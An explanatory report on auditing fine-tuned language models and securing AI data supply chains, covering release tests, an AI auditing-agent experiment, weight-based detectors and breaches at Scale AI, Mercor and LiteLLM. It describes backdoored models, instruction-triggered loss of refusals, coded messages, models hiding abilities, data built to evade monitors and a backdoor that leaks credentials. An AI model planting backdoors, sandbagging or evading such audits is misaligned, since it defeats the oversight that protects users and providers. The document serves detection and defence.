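If a model's true rate is 3% in every category, it has an 8% chance of failing any one category by bad luck in the smaller test. If the provider tests 13 categories and the results are independent, the model will fail at least one 67% of the time. In the larger test, it will almost always pass.

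The smaller test is also easier to pass by trying repeatedly. A model with a true rate of 8% in one category, and no problems elsewhere, passes 18% of the time. If the customer can submit five such models and the provider draws new requests each time, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Drug laboratories that retest a borderline batch and report only the pass raise its chance of passing in the same way. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either gate, which is fair to an honest customer but makes repeated attempts cheap. A provider could count the attempts and use a larger test after each failure.

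Keeping thresholds secret is reasonable, since a customer who knows the limit can aim just below it. Secrecy is much harder to justify for error rates. If the insurer knew that a test wrongly blocked one in five harmless models, it would have reason to ask for a retest before throwing away its data, while a fraudster would learn little about how to pass.

### Jobs that passed and then failed

Developers have complained on OpenAI's forum that the company's safety tests give inconsistent results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, one developer reports that a version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to plan data analyses failed the tests. The developer then repeated an earlier job whose model had passed, using the same data, seed and settings, but the resulting model failed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent further failures of this kind, and that the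 developer might need to wait a day or two before retrying. If that is correct, the fault was probably in OpenAI's system, not the data.

A developer in another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, reports that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe for newer models but accepted it for GPT-3.5. The developer had also run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting, and it flagged nothing. Tests can also malfunction. In May 2026, a developer reported that a refusal test was failing with internal errors in jobs on two base models.

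These are individual reports, and nobody outside OpenAI can check the data behind them. People also rarely post about jobs that passed, so the complaints can't be used to estimate a false positive rate. A drug laboratory has to establish how reproducible a test is before relying on it, and a provider could do the same fairly cheaply. It could test one model ten times, then train ten models on the same data and test each once. If the ten tests of the single model disagreed, the test would be unreliable. If they agreed but the ten models got different verdicts, the variation would come from training.

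The provider also needs change control for the test. If it changes the requests or the grading, a customer's next model may fail although the customer changed nothing. Recording the test version with each verdict would let both sides see that the test had changed. Before switching to a new version, the provider could also run it on some models that passed the old one.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

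On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On 2 July it also excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop accepting jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027.

On 14 January OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and every fine-tuned version of them. It announced this on 14 October, three months ahead. It usually gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

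OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for ending fine-tuning. OpenAI's only explanation for retiring older models in general is that it regularly does so as it launches safer and more capable ones.

An insurer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 is like a drug owner whose only contract factory is closing. The insurer cannot move the model because OpenAI keeps the weights, but it can take its letters and its own tests to another provider, train a new model there and test it from the beginning. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for all four base models, but using the old prompts with a new base model also requires testing.

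Microsoft has kept its service running longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers that they could train GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and use the resulting models until 31 March 2027. In April, three weeks before OpenAI began to withdraw, Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, cheaper and available in more regions. A customer who leaves OpenAI may therefore be able to keep fine-tuning an OpenAI model at Microsoft, but with a different release test.

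### What Tinker's terms require

OpenAI can screen a complete file before training starts, but on Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, the customer's program sends the data through a series of commands. One command calculates how the weights should change, and another applies the change. Thinking Machines Lab may not have the whole dataset before training begins, so it would probably have to do any screening as the data arrived.

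Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' content, by software or by hand. The company can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably suspects fraud or a security risk. The terms do not require a model to pass any safety test before the customer uses it.

The terms also put most of the legal risk on the customer. Thinking Machines Lab accepts no responsibility to the customer for fine-tuned models, and the customer must cover any claims that arise from its fine-tuning. With some exceptions, the company's liability is limited to $100 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is greater. A contract drug factory can sign a similar clause but would still have to follow GMP, whereas Tinker is not subject to any equivalent binding rules.

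The acceptable use policy in the terms bans fraudulent and harmful uses. It also bans uploading legally protected information, including health and financial details, which the insurer's letters probably contain. The insurer would have to remove these details or negotiate an enterprise contract, which overrides the standard terms. Tinker now lets organizations control which staff can train models and gives them an audit log, so the insurer could later work out who had trained which models.

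Together AI divides the work in a similar way for open-weight models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. The customer writes the training loop and Together runs the hardware. Together also sells evaluations as a separate product.

### No recall after a download

If OpenAI discovers that a fine-tuned model is dangerous, it can switch the model off, because the only copy is on its own computers. Thinking Machines Lab may let a customer download the weights of an open model along with the customer's changes. Suspending the customer's account afterwards does not disable the downloaded copy. The company forbids customers of a free research service to fine-tune or download some of its own models.

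*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight models, warns that developers cannot recall released weights. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* concedes that no single developer can control released weights and that modified versions can be hard to trace. It still argues against closing models, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed systems can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see.

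Even a difficult drug recall has advantages that a model recall lacks. A batch of syrup contains a fixed number of bottles, the maker knows who bought them, and they eventually expire. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, and the copies don't expire. The provider could notify every customer who downloaded a faulty model, and the insurer would probably stop using it, but a fraudster would not. The provider therefore has to run release tests on a downloadable model before customers can download it.

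A licence can forbid misuse of downloaded weights but cannot prevent it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers weights that the company releases itself, including modified versions. It prohibits phishing, malicious code and attempts to remove a model's safety measures for prohibited purposes. It also prohibits automated decisions that affect a person's insurance rights, so the insurer could have the model draft letters but could not let it reject claims by itself. An honest company's lawyers will read these rules, but the rules are unlikely to deter someone who already plans to commit fraud.

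Open-weight services have a reason not to block models, since a fraudster they turn away can train the same public model elsewhere. But the honest insurer needs a test as much at these services as at OpenAI. A service could run a standard safety test on every finished model and give the customer the results without blocking anything. The test would do little to stop fraud, but it would show customers faults they had not thought to look for.

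### Guidance for companies that run the models themselves

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers takes over work that a provider would otherwise do. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, lists access controls, monitoring, content safeguards and fixing security flaws among these duties. In October 2026, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA published guidance on managing them. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) describes this guidance as a shared classification of risks with evaluations and controls.

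The guidance covers 30 types of risk in five groups: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. According to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), the guidance warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on the task. It advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. If there is no signature, it advises them to record the model's integrity as an open risk.

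This order makes sense because behavioural tests are poor at finding backdoors. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. The researchers thought almost none of the security tools companies use today would detect the backdoor.

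But like a hash, a signature cannot show that the original model was safe. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the signature no longer matches. If the insurer trains a signed model on its letters, it needs to sign the new version itself and record which base model and dataset it used.

Some of the listed risks had no public test when the guidance came out, according to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026). Scale AI, which sells training data and customization services, wrote some of the missing tests and then used extra training to improve NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The company has a commercial interest in good results, but its test design is worth copying. Each test pairs requests the model should refuse with similar, legitimate requests it should answer. OpenAI's 13 categories cover only harmful output, so a model that refused everything could pass them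 all.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports results on a test of 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. Extra training reduced one model's risk score from 25.8 to 15.3, but its score for wrongly refusing harmless requests rose from 8.0% to 12.5%. The first stage of training alone reduced the risk score to 20.8 without adding refusals, so a company that cares more about helpfulness might stop after that stage.

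Those risk scores apply when the model reasons in writing before it answers. With reasoning turned off, the score was 56.4 before the extra training and 38.1 afterwards. Even after the extra training, the model scored worse without written reasoning than the original model did with it. A company might turn reasoning off to save time and money, in which case a release test run with it on would badly understate the risk.

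## An experiment in auditing fine-tuning jobs with an AI agent

The release tests at OpenAI and Microsoft check each finished model for set categories of harm. An auditor who has read the customer's data can tailor questions to the job. For example, if the same odd phrase keeps appearing in the data, the auditor can add it to a harmful request and see whether the model still refuses. Having people audit thousands of jobs this way would be slow and expensive, but an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools over many steps, might manage it.

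In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built and tested an AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs. With all its tools, the agent flagged the model in 56.2% of audits of harmful models and 1% of audits of harmless ones. Simpler checks had a much lower detection rate on the same models. The 1% figure is uncertain because it comes from a single flagged audit.

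### How the auditor works

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, which followed written instructions and had no extra training for the task. For each job, it could access the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. It decided when to stop investigating, usually after about 20 steps, and then produced a report and a risk score from 0 (no risk) to 10 (high risk).

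The researchers tried different combinations of six tools, which let the auditor:

- read the dataset one example at a time
- get a summary of the whole dataset from a cheaper model
- put the same question to the original and the fine-tuned model and compare the answers
- run a standard benchmark, the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023
- run a tailored version of the benchmark, changing the requests to suit what it had found in the data
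- write and run its own code

In one audit, the auditor noticed an unusual instruction in the customer's data and ran the tailored benchmark with it. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of the requests with this instruction, compared with 10% with an ordinary one. The original model gave no harmful answers even with the unusual instruction. These results show that the fine-tuning had taught the model to stop refusing when given that instruction. A tester who had not read the data would probably have found only the 10% rate.

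### Thirteen models, 20 audits each

The researchers made all 13 models through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The eight harmful ones included models that have backdoors, show emergent misalignment, exchange coded messages or stop refusing when they receive certain instructions. All eight got past the existing defences, and the researchers included each one only after confirming that it could produce harmful answers.

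They trained the five harmless models on ordinary but fairly awkward data. One dataset was Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that had weakened models' refusals in earlier experiments. The others were a second collection of helpful answers, protein sequences paired with diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for security courses.

For each set of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The researchers counted any score at or above a chosen threshold as a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful models but also flags more harmless ones, so they reported the detection rate at three false positive rates.

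| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
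| Ten pooled audits with dataset and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The row with summaries and code is the "all tools" version. The auditor did poorly without the dataset because it could not know which questions would reveal a problem. When it had only the dataset, it could suspect a problem but not confirm it. It improved most when it could turn its suspicions into a tailored test of 330 requests.

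More tools did not always help. Adding questions to the dataset lowered detection at the 1% rate from 23.1% to 20.3%. Extra tools raised the scores of harmful models but also of some harmless ones, so the researchers needed a higher threshold to keep false positives down.

Pooling the work of several auditors helped much more. Ten auditors examined a job separately, then another auditor read their reports, could open their full records, investigated for itself and gave the final score. With the same two tools, the detection rate with no false positives rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. One auditor may fixate on a few examples, and the final auditor can check whether the others found the same thing. Flagging every job that any of the ten auditors flagged would be a bad substitute, because if each auditor independently had a 1% false positive rate, this rule would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of harmless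 jobs.

### Why the auditor flagged harmless jobs

The auditor often gave a harmless model a high score because it had found a real fault. It gave the Kashmiri model a 4 in one report because the model sometimes tried to answer harmful requests in Kashmiri instead of refusing, though its answers were mostly gibberish. The protein model got a 6 in one report. It named diseases with unjustified confidence and answered some dangerous biological questions that the original model refused. The model trained on code for security courses also got a 6 in one report, and it wrote insecure code even for people who had not mentioned a course. In another audit, the Alpaca model answered a harmful request that the original had refused.

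The researchers counted a flag on any of these five models as an error because nobody had trained them for a harmful purpose. But a provider that wants to catch accidental damage to refusals would be glad to know about the Kashmiri model. It should still respond differently to an accident than to an attack. If the insurer's letters had weakened a model's refusals, the provider could suggest adding examples of proper refusals and retraining, whereas it should close a fraudster's account.

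A single score makes this distinction hard to draw. The provider could ask the auditor for two scores, one for signs of harmful intent in the data and one for how the finished model behaves. Staff should also read the reports. The auditor gave one harmful model an 8, which a threshold of 9 would let through, even though the report described severe flaws in the code the model wrote.

A skilled auditor that tries hard enough can also make almost any model misbehave. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original helps, provided the auditor tries equally hard with both.

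### One flagged audit out of 100

For the all-tools version, a 1% false positive rate means that one of the 100 audits of harmless models reached the threshold of 9. If a second had scored 9, the researchers would have had to raise the threshold to 10 to stay at 1%. Only 10 of the 160 audits of harmful models scored that high, so detection would have fallen from 56.2% to about 6%.

The version with summaries but no code caught 4.2% at the 1% rate, compared with 56.2% when the auditor could also run code, yet the two versions were almost equal at the 5% rate. The cause is probably similar here: a few harmless models got unusually high scores. Code is useful for decoding messages, but it is hard to believe that it made detection 13 times better at one threshold and barely mattered at the other.

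If all 100 audits were independent, one flag would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. But the audits covered only five models, and the auditor tends to find the same faults each time it examines the same model, so they were not independent. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same audits they used to measure the error rate, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new jobs. However, they picked difficult harmless datasets, so an ordinary provider might see fewer false flags.

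A provider could estimate the false-positive rate by auditing its own past jobs. If it audited 300 different jobs presumed harmless and flagged none, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Some of those jobs might turn out to be harmful, but staff could review every flag because there would be few of them.

The detection rate is uncertain too. It is an average over eight models, and Egler and colleagues found large differences between them. Real attackers would not use the eight types of attack equally and could choose whichever worked best. The backdoored model got some of the highest average scores, perhaps because Claude's training data covered backdoors. If so, the auditor may be best at finding harms that people have already described, much as the newer heparin tests mostly target one known contaminant.

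The researchers also tried to distract the auditor with misleading data. Their attempts failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Ten harmful jobs among 10,000

As with account checks, most flags are false alarms when harmful jobs are rare. If a share *h* of jobs is harmful, and the auditor has detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share of its flags that are correct is

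*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, 10 of them harmful. Nobody has published the real proportion, so this is only an illustration.

| Version | Harmful jobs flagged, of 10 | Harmless jobs flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and questions, at 1% | 2.0 | 100 |
| All tools, at 1% | 5.6 | 100 |
| All tools, at 5% | 6.0 | 500 |
| Ten pooled audits, no false positives | 4.9 | 0 |

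With all its tools, the auditor flags about 6 harmful and 100 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in 19 is correct, and it misses four harmful jobs. Lowering the threshold until the false positive rate reached 5% would not be worthwhile, since it would add 400 false alarms and catch, on average, less than half an additional harmful job.

The pooled version looks far better because it produced no false alarms, but that zero should be treated as cautiously as the 1%. If it also comes from 100 audits of harmless models, the true rate could be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 false alarms.

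An audit with the dataset and questions, which had a 20.3% detection rate, took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 that the researchers paid for an average fine-tuning job. The all-tools version costs more because it includes the benchmark and the summaries, but the researchers didn't say how much. Pooling ten of the simple audits would cost at least $10, plus the cost of the final auditor's work.

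Staff time can cost more than the audits. Suppose a reviewer spends two hours on each flag and costs $100 an hour. For 10,000 jobs, the simple version would cost $10,000 in audits and about $20,000 in reviews, or roughly $15,000 for each harmful job found. The pooled version would cost at least $100,000 in audits but only about $1,000 in reviews if it had no false positives, or about $20,000 for each harmful job found. It would also find more than twice as many harmful jobs.

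The $120 average is a poor guide for small jobs. Qi and colleagues' harmful job cost less than 20 cents, so a $1 audit would cost more than five times as much as the training. A provider could charge a minimum fee for every job to cover the audit, though the fee would mostly fall on students and others running small experiments.

### Newer auditors

Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind the best models, so 56.2% may understate what an AI auditor can do today. A more capable auditor would probably be better at eliciting harmful answers from harmful models, but it might also elicit them from harmless ones. Egler and colleagues saw both effects when they compared auditors using the dataset and questions. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, rightly gave harmless models low scores but could not elicit the harmful behaviour in the others. OpenAI's o3 fell between Qwen and Claude in sensitivity, detecting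 16.6% at the 1% rate compared with Claude's 20.3%.

A model's general ability does not seem to be enough for judging data before training. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked models to predict whether fine-tuning on a dataset would increase a particular fault, such as deception or flattery. On a test where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, about the same as chance.

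A more structured method reached 69.7%. A GPT-5 agent searched the dataset and wrote a report on any harmful patterns. A model then rated how consistently and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how common the fault was and how prone the original model was to it. The same ratings helped find bad examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed.

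Such a forecast might show the insurer whether training a model on letters that give false reasons for rejecting claims would make it dishonest in other ways. The customer could then fix the data before paying for training. But Chen and colleagues measured faults with multiple-choice questions, and when they removed suspect examples from a real dataset, the resulting models improved little in open-ended conversations. Data screening also has to work against people who are trying to defeat it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses.

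Other work tests auditors that cannot see the training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 models hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses. Its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time when it used ordinary conversation, and 58.0% of the time with its best tool, a second model that wrote many varied prompts for it. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. Sometimes the agent hardly used a tool, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it.

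These success rates are not comparable with the 56.2%. Every model in *AuditBench* had a hidden behavior, so the test does not measure how often the auditor would flag a harmless model.

### Checks that look inside the model

A provider has the weights of every model it trains, so it can use methods that an outside auditor can't. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained one adapter to make all of them report those behaviours truthfully. On nine models with covert harmful training, similar to some of Egler and colleagues' harmful models, the adapter's descriptions led to a correct finding 57.8% of the time, with five guesses allowed for each model.

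An agent with the adapter scored 59% on *AuditBench*, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for their own best tool, so the real improvement may be small. The adapter also has a high false positive rate, because it often makes a model report behaviours from the adapter's training that the model does not have. It is expensive to build but cheap to use.

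Other researchers skip the descriptions and measure how fine-tuning changed the model. Most of them report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC does not guarantee good detection when false positives must be rare. When Egler and colleagues' auditor only read the dataset, it had a higher AUROC than when it used all its tools (0.849 against 0.811), but it caught less than half as many harmful models at a 1% false positive rate.

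Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The method perfectly separated harmful from harmless training even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. However, the main tests used a model with only half a billion parameters and one kind of harmful data, bad medical advice. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, retested the method on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and got AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.73. Part of the drop may come from their use of LoRA, which trains only a few added weights. Parekh also got lower scores with LoRA, between 0.82 and 0.86.

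Bao and colleagues' own method, TRACE, needs only the weights. They first trained reference models on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks, and averaged the weight changes that each kind of training produced. They combined the last two averages into one harmless reference. For an unknown model, they find the amounts *a* and *b*, neither below zero, that make

*a* × (average harmful change) + *b* × (average harmless change)

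as close as possible to the model's actual change. The risk score is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

When 5% of the training examples were harmful, TRACE reached an AUROC of 0.995. It also distinguished models trained to answer harmful requests from models trained to refuse the same requests, so its results depended on what the model had learned and not just on the subject of the data. The provider would not have to read the insurer's letters or prompt the model, which is good for privacy.

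But TRACE finds only the kinds of harm it has references for. On backdoored models its AUROC was 0.232, worse than guessing, and it rose to only 0.721 after Bao and colleagues added backdoored reference models. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in controlled experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of 108 models with one poisoned task each, also shows the need for good references. Signals from inside the model always ranked the poisoned task among the top three suspects when the researchers had clean models fine-tuned on the same task for comparison, but did not always do so without them. Even with the clean models, one of the signals could not distinguish poisoning from ordinary training, because it ranked that task first in the clean models too. A provider will rarely have a clean version of a customer's model for comparison.

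Experiments may also make auditing look easier than it is. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that some researchers argue models fine-tuned for one narrow behaviour are unrealistically easy to detect. In a harder contest, auditors had to decide which of five models were deliberately hiding abilities, and they classified only one model correctly. Shenoy and colleagues later applied their adapter to the two models that were hiding abilities. Hidden abilities or something similar came up in 33% of the answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not hiding any, so the adapter found a real but weak signal.

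A weak signal can still help a provider decide which jobs to audit fully. Suppose a quick check of the weights picked out 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. Auditing those 1,000 with all the tools would flag about 5 harmful and 10 harmless jobs. A third of the flags would be correct, instead of one in 19, and the provider would pay for a tenth as many audits. These figures assume that the two checks miss different kinds of harm. If both tend to miss the same kinds, the audit would catch fewer of the harmful jobs.

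## Security failures at AI companies' vendors: Scale AI and Mercor

An auditor cannot tell from reading a training dataset who wrote it or who else has a copy. AI companies buy much of this data from outside vendors, and two of these vendors have had security failures. In 2025 reporters found that Scale AI had left clients' confidential documents open to anyone with the link. In 2026 hackers claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, after an attack on a software package called LiteLLM. Neither case shows that bad data reached a client's model.

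### What data vendors sell

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to help train AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). An expert working for a data vendor might write a question and a good answer, grade a model's answers, or build a practice task with software that scores each attempt. The insurer could hire retired claims handlers through such a vendor to write replies to invented letters.

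Mercor says it handles more than $2 million in payments a day, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Assuming a rate of $100 an hour, that would pay for 20,000 hours of work a day, far more than buyers could check by redoing it.

A buyer can read everything the vendor delivers and have its own experts redo a sample. But it usually can't see whether a doctor who signed up did the work, gave it to someone else or copied the answers from a chatbot. Subcontracting makes this harder to check, because the vendor may not know either. A contract drug manufacturer in Europe needs its client's written permission to subcontract, but an AI company has to negotiate such a rule with its vendors.

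One useful check is to hide questions with known answers among the real ones. Suppose 20 people grade answers for the insurer. Nineteen are right 95% of the time and one guesses between two options. Overall accuracy is still about 93%, which the insurer might attribute to a few hard questions. If each person gets 20 hidden questions, the guesser has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, and a careful grader has a 0.3% chance of getting fewer than 16. The insurer can then find the guesser easily, but only if the vendor labels each grade with a code for the grader.

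### Scale AI's open documents

Business Insider reviewed 85 Google Docs, totaling thousands of pages, that Scale AI had used to run projects for Google, Meta and xAI. Anyone with the link could open them. Five current and former contractors described the practice to Business Insider, and contractors called the system "incredibly janky". The documents contained internal instructions, training data and at least seven confidential Google manuals, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Other files listed contractors' email addresses and pay.

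Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. Meta declined to comment, and Google and xAI did not immediately respond, so it is unclear what these clients did. Nobody seems to dispute that the files were open. There was no sign that this had led to a breach, but that is weak evidence that no outsider read them.

Some of the files were also editable. An outsider who changed a grading manual could have affected every grade people gave afterwards, without editing the grades themselves. There is no report that anyone did this, and it is unclear whether the editable files included manuals still in use. Change control for the manuals, as in a drug factory, would guard against this.

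### How attackers reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free software library that connects applications to AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and later statements, which TechInformed summarizes, trace the attack through several companies' software:

1. On 19 March 2026 attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws.
2. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically as part of its release process. It believes that the attackers obtained its publishing credentials this way.
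3. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store for Python software.
4. The malicious versions searched each computer that ran them for passwords and access keys, and sent these to the attackers.

The Next Web dates the third step to 27 March, but LiteLLM's own account gives the time as 10:39 UTC on the 24th.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware because a bug in it crashed his computer. PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM had about 3.5 million downloads a day at the end of March, which would be about 97,000 in 40 minutes, though many of these would be of older, safe versions.

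Software developers can "pin" a component by naming the exact version they want. Without a pin, the computer may automatically install the newest version without anyone approving the change. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, but it had pinned the components in its official packaged version, and customers who used that version were unaffected.

Comparing the malicious files with LiteLLM's public source code would have revealed the malware, because the attackers uploaded it directly to PyPI and never added it to that code. LiteLLM later used this comparison to check its older releases. Checking the files against a hash published alongside them would not have revealed the malware, because the hash would have matched.

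### What the hackers took from Mercor

Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and hired outside investigators. Security researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP. A different group, Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples. The two groups may have worked together, but it was not clear how Lapsus$ got the data.

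The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These figures come from the hackers and from court filings. The Record reported that Lapsus$ claimed a smaller amount, hundreds of gigabytes. According to TechInformed, Mercor did not confirm in its early statements that any data had left its systems.

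The number of people affected is also uncertain. One lawsuit alleges more than 40,000, while another, described by SC Media, alleges at least 100. The lower figure is probably not an estimate, since many class actions in American federal courts need at least 100 members. Bindley (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that contractors had filed at least seven such suits by late April. They allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers.

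Mercor's clients also worried about the secrecy of their methods, because a vendor's files may show which data an AI company selects, how it wants answers graded and what it is trying to teach its next model. Several competitors used Mercor, so one breach could have exposed all their methods. A contract drug factory also holds several companies' secrets, but a stolen recipe does not make anyone's medicine unsafe. At an AI vendor, a thief with passwords might be able to alter training data as well as copy it.

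Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. By 4 April Anthropic had not commented publicly. Pausing work with a vendor can protect data the client hasn't yet sent, but it can't recover data the hackers already have.

The breach does not seem to have deterred Mercor's investors. Dina reports that in July the company was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice the figure from the previous October, though the deal might not have closed. Still, if a vendor can lose Meta's business and soon afterwards seek to double its valuation, clients can't assume that fear of a breach will make it careful.

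### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

A company that cannot inspect a vendor's security itself often asks for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses the vendor's controls, such as limits on who can open which files and the removal of former employees' accounts. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards, and only licensed accounting firms can issue the reports, according to Mondaq.

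A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. The auditor might pick 25 people who left during that time and check when each lost access. The report gives the auditor's opinion and describes the tests and any failures. Journal of Accountancy stresses that it is not a certification, so a buyer should read the report rather than rely on a badge on the vendor's website.

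ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Before issuing a certificate, a certification body audits whether the company assesses its security risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews whether they work. The certificate may cover only one office or product, so the buyer also has to check its scope.

Neither audit covers the quality of the training data. A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is required. Processing integrity comes closest to data quality because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. However, a vendor's system could store and deliver every grade correctly even if the grader was guessing. The auditor would also not normally check whether a doctor's answer came from a chatbot or another client's project.

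A SOC 2 report, unlike a drug supplier's certificate of analysis, contains no test results for what the buyer receives. The insurer should still ask for one before sending policyholders' letters to a vendor for grading, because a leak would be serious, but it would also need to check the grades separately.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. In a March 2026 post, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), accused it of helping hundreds of companies obtain reports without real checks. DeepDelver worked for one of Delve's clients and wrote the post with people from other clients. They had received an anonymous email about a public Delve spreadsheet that linked to confidential audit reports.

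DeepDelver alleged that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. The published security page for DeepDelver's company listed data recovery exercises that the company had never done. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes a further allegation that some conclusions were written before the review period ended. A Type 2 report covers how controls operated throughout that period, so the auditor would have judged them before it was over.

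The price was also surprisingly low. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, but paid $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour test by hired hackers. Even if the whole fee had gone to the hackers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the company got an automated scan instead of the test. DeepDelver also admits that the company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them.

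Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied faking anything. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the reports, and that the minutes and policies were only templates for customers to edit. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, later apologized to customers for falling short of the company's standards. He offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from Delve's network and halted automation that interacted with audits. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen data and mixed it with fabricated claims.

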